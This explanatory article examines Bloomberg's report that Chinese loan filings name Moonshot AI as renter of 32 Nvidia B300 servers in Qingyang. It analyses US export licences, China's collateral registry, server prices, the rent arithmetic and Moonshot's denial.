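# The loan filings that name Moonshot AI as a renter of Nvidia B300 servers in China

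## What was reported, and who and what is involved

On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi AI models, had signed a contract in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. These are among the most powerful AI chips on the market, and shipping them to China requires a US government licence. The servers, made by the American company Super Micro, are in Qingyang, a city in western China, and have a stated value of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg found the deal in loan filings. According to the filings, the servers' owner borrowed from a bank to buy them and pledged its income from a contract with Moonshot to the bank. Moonshot disputes the filings and says it had no part in the loan.

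Bloomberg's reporters read the documents themselves. Other outlets repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't independently confirm it. These include the technology site The Next Web, with Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, and two Chinese-language outlets, Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, with *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片*, and Hong Kong's HK01, with *黃仁勳出軌丨諜影重重下 月之暗面被指內地租用Nvidia頂級AI晶片*. Stan treats the 432 million yuan as the price of the rental, while HK01, Lianhe Zaobao and the Hong Kong daily The Standard treat it as the value of the machines.

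### The companies

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, founded the company with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin in March 2023, and it has about 300 employees. Its Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", and the customer in the loan papers is Beijing Dark Side of the Moon Technology Co., which HK01 identifies as Moonshot's main operating company.

Moonshot became famous for Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model behind only two US models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Moonshot's sales were running at $300 million a year by July, up from $200 million in April, according to Curry's *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (2026).

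Moonshot is also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed a Chinese report of a confidential application in September. People cited in The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) later said that Moonshot plans to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise as much as $5 billion, after a private round at a valuation of about $50 billion. So future shareholders, as well as Washington, have reason to ask where Moonshot gets its computing power.

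Lingmeixin (Beijing) Technology Co. owns the servers. It describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones, and it bought the servers from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, according to Stan. Beijing Zhongguancun Bank lent it 200 million yuan ($30 million) for the purchase. Neither Lingmeixin nor the bank answered Bloomberg's requests for comment.

Nvidia designs the chips, and Super Micro Computer builds servers around them. Both are American companies. Nvidia told Bloomberg that the companies in the August purchase are not its customers and get no replacement products, service or support from it. Super Micro said it did no business with those companies. Both statements can be true even if the servers are in Qingyang, because hardware may pass through several resellers before it reaches the final buyer.

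### B300 servers, and why AI companies rent them

The B300 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. AI companies need these chips to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The B300 belongs to Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which replaced the Hopper chips.

Customers normally install B300s in servers, each with eight of the GPUs working as a unit. The datasheet for one such machine, Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NB3RT*, lists eight B300s with a total of 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, two Intel processors, and special links over which the GPUs exchange data. Super Micro advertises the machine for training, inference, drug discovery and fraud detection, so one can't infer a renter's purpose from the type of server.

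According to Supermicro, each chip can draw 1,100 watts, and one rack holds up to four of the air-cooled servers. If the servers in Qingyang follow this standard design, they contain 256 chips in all, which would draw about 280 kilowatts, not counting cooling or the servers' other components. The servers would fit into eight racks, which take up only part of a room in a data centre.

Industry sources in UDN's *輝達B300伺服器在陸售價幾乎翻倍...每座將近100萬美元* put the price of one B300 server at about $550,000 in the US and about $1 million in China. The buyer also has to find a building, power, cooling and staff, and still owns the servers when a better generation comes out. A company that rents can use servers without buying and running them all itself, as Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) explains. It can also add capacity faster when demand jumps.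 In July, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose so much that the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

Moonshot rents computing on a large scale. It has an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors, to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed at the end of July. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), said the company rents the computing it uses to train its models and prefers suppliers abroad. A contract for 32 rented servers is consistent with the company's reliance on renting. The servers' location in China fits less well with a preference for foreign suppliers, though Moonshot may still rent in China if it is short of chips.

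### Qingyang

Gansu province, in northwest China, is one of the country's national computing hubs, and the city of Qingyang is the data-centre cluster inside it, though press accounts call the city itself a hub. *Qingyang makes strides in national data center cluster* (Yan and Ma, 2025) dates the start to late 2021, when the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and three other ministries approved the Gansu hub.

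China's "eastern data, western computing" programme has eight hubs. Most of the demand for computing comes from the east, where land and energy are running short, and an official of the planning agency gave this as the reason to build in the west (Yicai Global, *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*). Each hub is to develop energy-efficient, low-carbon clusters of data centres, according to an article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's site (2022).

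At the end of 2024, the Qingyang cluster had 31,000 racks and a capacity of 51,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). A year later its capacity had passed 100,000 petaflops, and the provincial government expected more than 150,000 in 2026, according to China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (2026).

Qingyang's hub status is a planning designation. It makes the city an unsurprising place for a Beijing company to put AI servers, and eight racks would hardly stand out among more than 31,000. But it is not evidence that the Chinese state was involved in this deal, and it does not affect what US law allows.

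### The export licence, and renting inside China or abroad

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The US has kept Nvidia's most advanced chips from China since 2022. Shipping Blackwell chips to China requires a specific licence, and President Trump has said he does not want them sent there, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Blackwell chips surface at Shanghai data centre linked to blacklisted Megaspeed*.

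This is why some press accounts call the B300 "banned" in China and others say that it needs a licence. Although the two descriptions are equivalent for most purposes, the difference matters here because a licence would have made the shipment lawful under US rules, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained one. A US licence would not lift China's own restrictions. Chinese policy also blocks imports of Blackwell chips as the country tries to build up its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

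The licence rule for shipments concerns where the chip goes, and this is what separates renting in China from renting abroad. Suppose that a company in Malaysia lawfully owns B300 servers and sells computing time on them to a customer in Beijing. The servers stay in Malaysia and only data cross the border. The usual term for this is remote access, and for years Chinese AI companies used it to work with chips that they could not import. As late as 6 November 2026, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, could describe it as a loophole: US law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. (Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.)

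If the same servers were in Qingyang, in Gansu, an engineer logging in from Beijing might notice no difference, but somebody would have needed a licence to bring the chips into China. *The Serial Number*, Berlinski's commentary on a similar case in Shanghai, accepts that the law treats the two locations differently but doubts that this matters much in practice. That doubt is fair if the concern is how much computing a Chinese company can use. Location does make at least one practical difference, though, because the US can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia and has far less influence over one in Gansu.

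The legal gap has since narrowed. In the week after Bloomberg's report, the Commerce Department announced that certain data centres abroad would need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Existing suppliers would have 90 days to get one. Moonshot then reportedly withdrew from a $150 million deal for B300 capacity in Indonesia. It had agreed to pay about half of that sum upfront, where around 15 percent is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The company has not publicly confirmed the deal, according to Exame. The new licence requirement does not affect the servers in Qingyang, where the older rule on shipments applies.

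### The order of events

The dates from August onwards come from Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the Bloomberg report.

- 16 July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, by the date in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The weights, the files that others need to run the model themselves, follow on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
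- 22 July: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accuses Moonshot of having obtained restricted Nvidia hardware. He published no evidence, as ChinaTechNews.com Staff, in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), point out.
- 4 August: Lingmeixin and Beijing Zhongguancun Bank sign two loan contracts.
- 6 August: The bank registers details of the contracts in the credit registry, a database that the credit agency of China's central bank maintains.
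- 3 November: Bloomberg asks Moonshot, Lingmeixin and the bank for comment. After this, Moonshot's name no longer appears in the registry's documents on the loan.
- 10 November: Bloomberg publishes its report.

The dates are a reason to treat the July accusation and the November report separately. Kimi K3 was already public when Lingmeixin and the bank signed their contracts. Unless Moonshot had access to these 32 servers well before the August paperwork, they were not used to train that model, and Kratsios must have had other hardware in mind. The papers can make his accusation more believable in a general way, because they suggest that Moonshot was willing to use such chips, but they cannot confirm it.

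### What a judge of the case has to settle

The report tends to reach readers as a single claim, that Moonshot used banned chips. It is really several claims, and they can come apart. Someone may have broken US law by sending the servers to China even if Moonshot never touched them. Moonshot may equally have signed a rental contract without knowing how the chips had entered the country. And if both the contract and the breach are real, the machines may still be too few to matter much. The questions are best taken in this order, since the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

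1. What did Lingmeixin and the bank put in the loan papers, and do the figures agree with one another?
2. Was Moonshot a party to the rental contract, or did somebody use its name without its knowledge?
3. Where did the servers come from, and through whose hands did they pass on the way to Qingyang?
4. Did anyone break US or Chinese law, and if so was it the exporter, the sellers, the owner or the renter?
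5. How much could 256 chips add for a company that already has the use of about 20,000?
6. What can the US government or the manufacturers still do about servers that are already inside China?

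## Reading the loan filings and checking their sums

Bloomberg based its story on entries in a registry where Chinese lenders record their claims on borrowers' equipment and income. The Credit Reference Center of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, has run it as a single nationwide system since 1 January 2021, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2021). Before that, anyone checking whether a company had mortgaged its machines had to ask in person at a local office of the market regulator, as a Chinese lawyer explains on the legal site Conventus Law. By June 2025 the system had 152,000 registered users, including banks and leasing companies, according to China Daily.

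### Why a lender registers

A bank that lends against servers can't tell by looking at them whether the owner has already promised them as collateral to another lender. If the owner defaults and the servers are auctioned, then under China's Civil Code the proceeds go to lenders in the order they registered their claims, with unregistered lenders last. Registration matters even more for a receivable, which is money a customer owes under a contract, because the lender's pledge doesn't legally exist until the lender registers it.

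Beijing Zhongguancun Bank therefore had good reason to register quickly, and it did so two days after signing. In *China to Implement Unified Registration for Pledge of Movable Property and Rights*, the People's Bank of China similarly says that registration is meant to make lenders more certain of enforcing their claims, which lowers the risk and cost of credit and makes them more willing to lend.

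The bank was protecting 200 million yuan and had nothing obvious to gain from naming a customer it didn't believe in. But it may have been mistaken. If Lingmeixin had shown it a forged contract, the bank would have registered that too.

### How an entry gets into the registry

The People's Bank of China (2021) laid down the procedure in an order that took effect in February 2022. For a loan like this one, it works as follows:

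1. The lender and the borrower agree on what the entry will contain.
2. The lender, or an agent acting for it, fills in the entry. It must give the registered name, address, legal representative and identifying codes of both lender and borrower.
3. The lender describes the collateral. A general description is enough if a reader can reasonably identify the property from it. The two sides may also agree to include the size of the debt.
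4. The lender sets how long the entry will last, from one month to 30 years, according to when the borrower has to repay.
5. The system records the time, assigns a number and issues a certificate, along with a code that the lender needs for any later change.

Under the order, the lender does the filing, which must include details of the parties, a description of the collateral and a term. It doesn't have to include the loan agreement, although Lianhe Zaobao writes that Chinese companies must submit theirs to the database. The bank chose to include anything else Bloomberg's reporters found in the record.

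Anyone who signs up can search the registry, but they have to enter the borrower's registered name. The borrower in this deal is Lingmeixin. A search for Moonshot would bring up only loans for which Moonshot itself had given security, so it would not have turned up this entry. To look for similar deals, one would have to guess which companies might own the servers and search for each of them.

### Who checks whether an entry is true

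The registry's staff don't check the sums in the filings. Under the State Council's December 2020 decision, which created the unified system, the parties make their own entries and are responsible for making sure they are true, complete and legal. The Credit Reference Center neither approves entries in advance nor examines their substance. A central bank help page describes the certificate as a faithful record of what the parties entered and when.

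The bank does have to check, because the same People's Bank of China order tells lenders to examine strictly whether the collateral is genuine and to search the registry for earlier claims on it. A party that files false material is liable for any damage this causes. Chinese regulators' guidance to banks on such loans also tells them to test the value of collateral against purchase contracts, invoices, customs declarations, inspection certificates and market prices. If Beijing Zhongguancun Bank followed this guidance, its loan file, which isn't public, should hold much better evidence about the servers than the registry does.

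The entry is strong evidence that the bank recorded a claim against Lingmeixin in these terms on 6 August, because the system itself logs the time of filing and the bank's user account. It is fairly good evidence that the bank and Lingmeixin had agreed on the terms.

The entry is weaker evidence that the servers exist, contain B300 chips and stand in Qingyang. The bank had a duty and a financial reason to check, but false offers were circulating at the time. On 3 August, the day before the contracts, Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍；大厂集体绕开算力中转站* reported that some B300 servers offered for immediate delivery did not exist. One source knew of at least three or four such cases, in which the supposed sellers wanted buyers' financial and purchasing data. Those scams targeted buyers, not banks, but they show that paperwork could circulate for a B300 server that did not exist. Serial numbers would help confirm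 that the servers are real. Lenders recorded them for the Blackwell machines in Shanghai that Business Today describes.

The entry is even weaker evidence of Moonshot's part in the deal. The order requires identifying codes for the lender and the borrower, and Moonshot was neither. Its name appears in the description of the collateral because it is the customer who is supposed to pay. The registration procedure doesn't require the customer to sign, confirm or even know about the entry. The bank may well have asked Moonshot for confirmation before lending the money, but a registry entry alone can't show whether it did.

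### The two contracts of 4 August

Lingmeixin and the bank signed two contracts that day. According to the filings, the bank lends Lingmeixin 200 million yuan, secured by the 32 servers and a receivable of 345.6 million yuan, which Moonshot's main operating company is to pay for using the servers.

Lianhe Zaobao calls both documents loan agreements, while Stan describes a single loan. Both can be right if the bank drew up one contract for each kind of security, since the registry treats a mortgage of equipment and a pledge of receivables as separate types. Alternatively, the bank may have split the loan in two. The totals are the same in either case.

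Moonshot's payments can service the loan, and if they stop, the bank can sell the servers. Without the receivable, the bank would depend on the servers' resale price, which is risky for hardware that the manufacturer won't repair. If it had only the receivable, it would depend entirely on one young company's ability to pay.

According to a note in the filings, Moonshot can use the computing power but does not own the equipment. The bank needs this to be so, because Lingmeixin can't mortgage servers that belong to somebody else. The arrangement would also suit a customer in Moonshot's position. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported for Reuters that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. But the landlord keeps ownership in every rental, so I would not read the note as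 a sign that anybody was hiding something.

The rental contract, between Lingmeixin and Moonshot, is a third document. Bloomberg dates it to August, but the contracts of 4 August are between Lingmeixin and its bank. This leaves some doubt about how firm Moonshot's commitment was when the bank lent the money. The English version of the People's Bank of China's order on registration, *Measures for the Unified Registration of Movable Property and Rights Guarantees* (2021), defines receivables to include income from leasing out equipment, and covers future claims as well as existing ones. A lender may therefore register rent that no customer owes yet.

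### Dividing up the totals

The filings give three totals: 432 million yuan for the servers, 200 million for the loan and 345.6 million for the receivable. Bloomberg divided the server total by 32 to get 13.5 million yuan per server, which The Standard repeats. The other results here are calculations from the reported totals and do not come from the filings.

At the press reports' exchange rate of about 6.67 yuan to the dollar, 13.5 million yuan is $2.03 million. If each server holds eight B300s, that is about $253,000 a chip, although the price also covers the rest of the server, including the processors, memory and casing.

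The loan is 46 percent of the stated value, or 6.25 million yuan a server. If Lingmeixin paid 432 million yuan, it had to get the other 232 million ($35 million) elsewhere. That is a lot of money for a drone distributor, and the press accounts don't explain where it came from. Lingmeixin may have had investors, credit from the seller or an advance from its customer. It may also have paid less than 432 million.

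The receivable comes to 10.8 million yuan a server, which is exactly 80 percent of the stated value. Separate negotiations over the hardware price and the rent would be unlikely to produce such a round ratio, so somebody probably calculated one figure from the other. Lingmeixin might have set the total rent at 80 percent of the equipment's value, or the bank might have counted only 80 percent of a larger sum.

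The figures agree with one another, which rules out a typing error in one of the totals but little else. Someone who invented the numbers could easily have made them consistent.

### What a B300 server cost in China

Pan and colleagues report April prices of about 7 million yuan per server in China and $550,000 in the US. By that measure, 13.5 million yuan for each of Lingmeixin's servers looks implausibly high, at nearly twice the Chinese price and 3.7 times the American one.

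But the Chinese price rose steeply over the summer. Leiphone reported on 3 August that sellers were asking more than 12 million yuan for immediate delivery and changing their prices daily instead of weekly. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the Financial Times's figure for June, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives the same newspaper's figure for October. In late November, Washington Post reporters asked traders for prices at an electronics market in Shenzhen. The Insider's *WP* and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, both report the traders' answers.

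| Date | Price of one B300 server in China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | Pan and colleagues |
| After the Spring Festival, 2026 | somewhat over 4 million yuan | Leiphone |
| End of April | about 7 million yuan | Pan and colleagues |
| June | over 8 million yuan | Thubron |
| 3 August | over 12 million yuan | Leiphone |
| 4 August | 13.5 million yuan | Loan filings |
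| Late September | $2 million (about 13.3 million yuan) | The Insider |
| October | $2.8 million (about 18.7 million yuan) | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November | $3 million to $3.4 million (about 20 million to 23 million yuan) | The Insider, Ferreira |

These are mostly asking prices from anonymous traders, so none is precise. Tom's Hardware also calls the B300 system a "rack", although its international price of about $600,000 fits a single server. The trend is still clear, and a price of 13.5 million yuan in early August fits it.

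The price also depended heavily on how the buyer took delivery. The Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* listed prices for "high-end" servers in the week to 24 September without naming the model. The prices suggest B300s or something similar. A batch of nearly 128 servers in Shenzhen cost 13.9 million yuan each, and a pair of servers cost 16.88 million each. Servers for later delivery cost 9.2 million to 9.7 million yuan, and those for delivery in Hong Kong cost $1.1 million to $1.55 million. A buyer of 32 servers could therefore have paid well under or well over 13.5 million yuan each for much the same equipment.

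### What "350 percent more" means

Stan and The Standard both report Bloomberg's estimate that $2 million a server is about 350 percent more than the going rate in the US. "350 percent more" means 4.5 times as much, so the estimate implies a US price of about $450,000.

Other figures for the American price vary. Thubron gives about $400,000, and The Insider cites an estimate of $500,000 to $600,000 from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. At these prices, the stated value is between 3.4 and 5.1 times the American price. At Reuters' figure of $550,000, it is about 270 percent higher. Bloomberg's percentage is therefore plausible, though on the high side.

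By August, every B300 buyer in China was paying far more than the American price, so a mark-up of this size is weak evidence of anything odd in the loan filings. The Chinese price from the same week is the better comparison.

### Three explanations for 13.5 million yuan

Scarcity alone explains the price of 13.5 million yuan. Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the spring rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. By August, according to Leiphone, one large company in eastern China was trying to buy possibly more than 10,000 B300 servers and was pressing suppliers to serve it first. Sellers were already asking more than 12 million yuan, so 13.5 million is at most an eighth higher.

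Another possibility is that Lingmeixin or the seller inflated the value to get a bigger loan. Banks normally lend a share of the collateral's value, so a higher valuation lets a borrower borrow more. If Lingmeixin had bought its servers at April's price of 7 million yuan each, they would have cost 224 million yuan in total, and the bank's 200 million yuan would have covered 89 percent of that. The loan would still have looked cautious on paper, at 46 percent of the stated value.

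However, the bank would have been hard to fool about the market price, because traders were quoting it every day. It also lent only 6.25 million yuan per server, less than a server had cost in April, so selling the servers could have repaid the loan even if prices had fallen back to the April level. A high valuation may have helped Lingmeixin, but the bank did not need one to justify this loan.

In Stan's account, 432 million yuan is instead the value of the rental. It would then be the price of a whole service contract, perhaps including electricity, cooling and maintenance. This reading fits the 80 percent well, because Moonshot would still owe exactly 345.6 million yuan if it had paid a fifth in advance. The Jakarta Post's report on Moonshot's Indonesian deal puts the typical advance at about 15 percent, which is not far from a fifth.

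Most other accounts, including Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*, take the 432 million yuan as the value of the servers, though they all rely on Bloomberg. The comparison with the US is a better argument against Stan's reading, because it implies an American figure near $450,000, about the price of a B300 server there. The 13.5 million yuan is also close to what it cost to buy a server in China that week, which would be a coincidence if the figure described a rental. The 432 million yuan is therefore more likely to be the value of the servers, and scarcity is the most likely reason it is so high.

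### What the receivable suggests about the rent

The press accounts don't give the length of the rental, which is needed to work out the monthly rent. The table therefore shows the monthly rent for several possible lengths, assuming that the receivable is the whole rent and that Moonshot pays it in equal monthly instalments.

| Length of contract | Rent per server per month | Monthly rent as a share of 13.5 million yuan |
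| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 900,000 yuan | 6.7% |
| 24 months | 450,000 yuan | 3.3% |
| 36 months | 300,000 yuan | 2.2% |
| 48 months | 225,000 yuan | 1.7% |
| 60 months | 180,000 yuan | 1.3% |

A five-year contract would give a rent of 180,000 yuan a month, close to the 190,000 that Pan and colleagues reported as the top rent in April. The match may be accidental, because the April figure was for a one-year contract when a server cost 7 million yuan. A longer contract usually lowers the monthly rent, while the jump in server prices should have raised it.

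Rents for the H200, the best of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, provide another check. On 8 September, SMM's *Kunlunxin R200 Quoted at 2,650 Yuan, Domestic Inference Hits Low Price Range* listed H200 servers in north-west China at 128,000 yuan a month on five-year rentals, when such a server cost about 5.4 million yuan to buy. Over five years the rent adds up to 7.7 million yuan, over 40 percent more than the purchase price. Later that month, SMM reported five-year rentals in Guizhou at 120,000 to 125,000 yuan a month, when an H200 server cost about 6 million yuan, so the total rent was 20 to 25 percent more than the purchase price.

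Lingmeixin's terms would be much worse, and few owners would knowingly agree to them. Over five years it would collect 10.8 million yuan on a server worth 13.5 million, and would then own a five-year-old machine without manufacturer support. It would also have to pay interest.

The deal would make more commercial sense if the contract ran for about three years, or if it ran for five but Lingmeixin paid much less than 13.5 million yuan a server. With a three-year contract, the monthly rent would be 2.2 percent of the server's value. SMM's three-year rents for H200 servers, at 135,000 to 143,000 yuan a month, are almost the same share of their price. With a five-year contract, if Lingmeixin's rent had the same relation to its costs as in the H200 contracts, it paid between 7.5 million and 9 million yuan a server, roughly the market price from April to June. The loan would then have covered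 70 to 83 percent of the purchase, which would explain most of the missing 232 million yuan.

Both versions are only reasonable guesses, because H200 rents are a rough guide to B300 rents and the receivable may not be the whole rent. The original certificate could help narrow the possibilities, because the lender has to set an entry's term according to when the borrower must repay. A bank that relies on rent for repayment would normally want its money back before the rental ends, so an entry that lasted four or five years would make a three-year rental less likely.

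### How retellings changed the story

Some outlets made errors when they repeated Bloomberg's report that could mislead readers. The most serious error concerns Super Micro. Asianet Newsable wrote that Moonshot got the servers "through a deal with Super Micro", but according to the loan papers, Super Micro built the machines and Lingmeixin rents them out. The same article later correctly calls them Super Micro servers, so the writer probably just shortened the sentence too far. The result is an accusation that an American company dealt directly with Moonshot. The papers don't support this, and Super Micro's own statement contradicts it.

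The registry is open to any registered user who knows the borrower's name, though the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) calls the filings secret financial documents, which suggests a leak. The central bank's credit agency received and stored the entry, as it does for any lender. Other outlets write of documents "filed with Beijing regulators", which can sound as if Chinese officials had reviewed or approved the deal.

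The Standard also writes that Moonshot "tapped" the chips this summer, and Asianet Newsable writes that it "accessed" them. A rental contract gives a customer the right to use servers, but showing that Moonshot's engineers ever logged in to these would require other evidence, such as usage records, invoices or payments to Lingmeixin.

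## Weighing Moonshot's denial and the removal of its name

A Moonshot spokesperson told Bloomberg in a short emailed statement that the company currently has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. The spokesperson also said that Moonshot had not taken part in or authorised the loan or the security for it, and knew nothing about them. HK01 and Lianhe Zaobao give the statement in Chinese. Moonshot also disputes the accuracy of the documents, but the press accounts don't give the details it considers wrong. Moonshot doesn't appear to have issued a fuller statement since.

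### What Moonshot denied and what it left out

The word "currently" limits the first denial to November. The denial would be true even if Moonshot had signed a contract with Lingmeixin in August and ended it in October. Stan leaves the word out, which makes the denial sound broader than it was. But spokespeople often write "currently" out of habit, so the word isn't an admission of an earlier contract.

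Even with that limit, the denial has some force. A contract worth 345.6 million yuan for 32 servers would normally run for years, so an August contract should still have been in effect in November. If the spokesperson told the truth, Moonshot either never had a contract with Lingmeixin or had one that ended within about three months.

Moonshot's denial about the financing is weak evidence that it didn't rent the servers. The loan was between Lingmeixin and its bank, so Moonshot could have rented all 32 servers and still have told the truth about the financing.

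Moonshot took a bigger risk when it said it knew nothing of the loan, because a careful bank would have asked it about the contract before lending. If the bank has a confirmation with Moonshot's seal, either this denial is false or somebody forged the seal.

As reported, Moonshot did not say whether it had a service contract in August or whether it uses B300s through another firm. Bloomberg had reported in July, however, in a story that Reuters relayed, that Moonshot could use Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Moonshot may have answered only the questions Bloomberg asked, which are not public.

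Alibaba's reply to the same July story shows why a denial's exact wording matters. Alibaba called the "alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot" groundless, but The Next Web pointed out that this denied the type of chip, not the deal. The denial could therefore be true even if there was a deal for a different chip.

### How a registry entry changes

The central bank's 2021 order sets out who may change a registry entry and when. The 2019 operating rules of the People's Bank of China Credit Reference Center describe what people searching the registry see after a change. The center may have revised those rules since the order took effect.

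| Change | Who makes it | Grounds | What a search finds afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment | The lender, with the borrower's agreement | The entry has errors or gaps, or the facts have changed | A certificate with the latest position |
| Cancellation | The lender | The debt no longer exists, or the lender has used or given up its security | The cancelled entry, for up to 180 days |
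| Objection | The borrower or another interested party | The lender refuses to correct the entry | The original entry, which an objection doesn't alter |
| Revocation | The Credit Reference Center | A court or arbitration ruling, or a lender's request to remove an entry it has already cancelled | Nothing online |

Moonshot would not normally have had the bank's code for changing the entry. It could ask the bank for a correction and, if the bank refused, file an objection. It would then have had to notify the bank within seven days and start a lawsuit or arbitration within 30 days, or the center would have removed the objection.

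Moonshot's name disappeared in the week between Bloomberg's questions and its report, which is too soon for a court case to have removed it. An objection would have left the name in place. If the 180-day rule still applies, a simple cancellation would have left it in place too.

Most likely, the bank amended the entry. This fits HK01's report that the documents were still there but no longer mentioned Moonshot. Alternatively, the bank may have registered the receivable separately from the servers, cancelled that entry and asked the center to revoke it. Under the 2019 rules, the center has three working days to carry out a revocation it has approved, so there was just enough time. In both cases the bank, or somebody using its code, must have acted, and an amendment also required Lingmeixin's agreement.

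It is less clear whether the public can still retrieve the August version. The system gives every amendment its own time, number and certificate, so there should be a record of the change. But neither the order nor the 2019 rules guarantee that searchers can open the version an amendment replaced. The center keeps cancelled, expired and revoked entries offline for 15 years, and the 2019 rules let the parties concerned apply to search them.

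Bloomberg may have official proof of what it saw, because users of the registry can request a numbered certificate that records the time and results of a search. Anyone can check the number on the registry's home page. The press accounts don't mention whether Bloomberg requested a certificate before it contacted the companies.

### What the removal can show

Moonshot's name had been in the entry for three months and disappeared within days of Bloomberg's questions, so the questions very probably prompted the change. The reason for the change is still unclear, because the bank would have used the same procedure to correct a false name, to record that a contract had ended, or to hide a customer who was still paying rent. Moonshot had a motive to ask for the removal whether the entry was true or false, since it was preparing to list its shares and the White House had already accused it of using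 restricted chips.

It would help to know whether the bank removed only Moonshot's name or the whole receivable. A pledge of receivables depends on registration, so a bank counting on 345.6 million yuan would hardly delete the whole item to spare a customer embarrassment. It could have deleted only the name, because the order allows a general description of the collateral. If the amended entry still lists a receivable of 345.6 million yuan, the bank probably still expects somebody to pay it. If the receivable was also removed, the bank gave up security worth more on paper than the loan, most likely because it had learned that the contract was false or had ended. It isn't clear from the press accounts which of these happened, but a search of the registry for Lingmeixin may show it.

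### What the bank should have checked

In their 2022 guidance, the regulators tell banks to check whether the movement of money and goods matches the business records. When a supplier borrows against what a large customer owes it, the customer should pay into a dedicated account. If the customer has clearly accepted its duty to pay, the bank may assess the borrower less strictly. Otherwise, the bank should examine the borrower's own finances and whether the income from the deal will cover the loan. One question in a People's Bank of China guide to this kind of lending is why the customer's cooperation is necessary.

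Moonshot was a much stronger company than Lingmeixin. A bank in this position would normally want Moonshot to provide a copy of the service contract with its seal, written confirmation of the debt, and a promise to pay the rent into an account the bank controls. The bank would also check the seal and the signatory with Moonshot directly, using contact details that didn't come from Lingmeixin. It is unknown whether Beijing Zhongguancun Bank did any of this.

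### A real contract and a cleaned-up record

Moonshot may have signed in August and still been renting the servers in November, and the bank may have removed Moonshot's name because a reporter had noticed it. This would explain the timing of the removal and fit the filings well, including the note that Moonshot could use the computing power without owning the machines. It would also be consistent with Moonshot's shortage of computing power in July.

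Moonshot's statement that it had no current relationship with Lingmeixin is the main difficulty for the view that the contract was still running. If it was, the statement was false, which is much worse than evasive. Moonshot would also have been taking a serious risk so soon before a share listing, because the banks and auditors preparing a listing normally examine a company's large contracts.

Moonshot could have avoided lying by ending the contract, or moving it to another company, between Bloomberg's questions and its reply. Lingmeixin would have had to agree within days. The bank would also have had a say, because it stood to lose the income backing its loan.

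If this explanation is right and the bank did its job, the bank has Moonshot's confirmation on file and had probably received some rent by November. Moonshot's claim that it knew nothing about the loan would then be hard to defend.

### A name used without authority

Lingmeixin had an obvious motive to invent a famous customer, because the bank had little reason to lend a drone distributor 200 million yuan on its own credit. Such a fraud need not have ended in default, because B300 servers were so scarce that Lingmeixin could have expected to find other tenants and repay the bank from their rent. This explanation fits everything Moonshot said. It also fits the removal of Moonshot's name, because the order requires the lender to correct errors in an entry.

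A forgery would mean, though, that the bank failed at a basic check. The bank, the borrower and the supposed customer all have Beijing addresses or names, and one call to Moonshot's finance department could have exposed the forgery. Banks do make such mistakes, especially when the borrower supplies the contact details and good collateral makes the loan look safe.

Moonshot's wording is also milder than one would expect if the documents were forged. As reported, the company didn't accuse Lingmeixin of misusing its name or say that it had never signed a contract.

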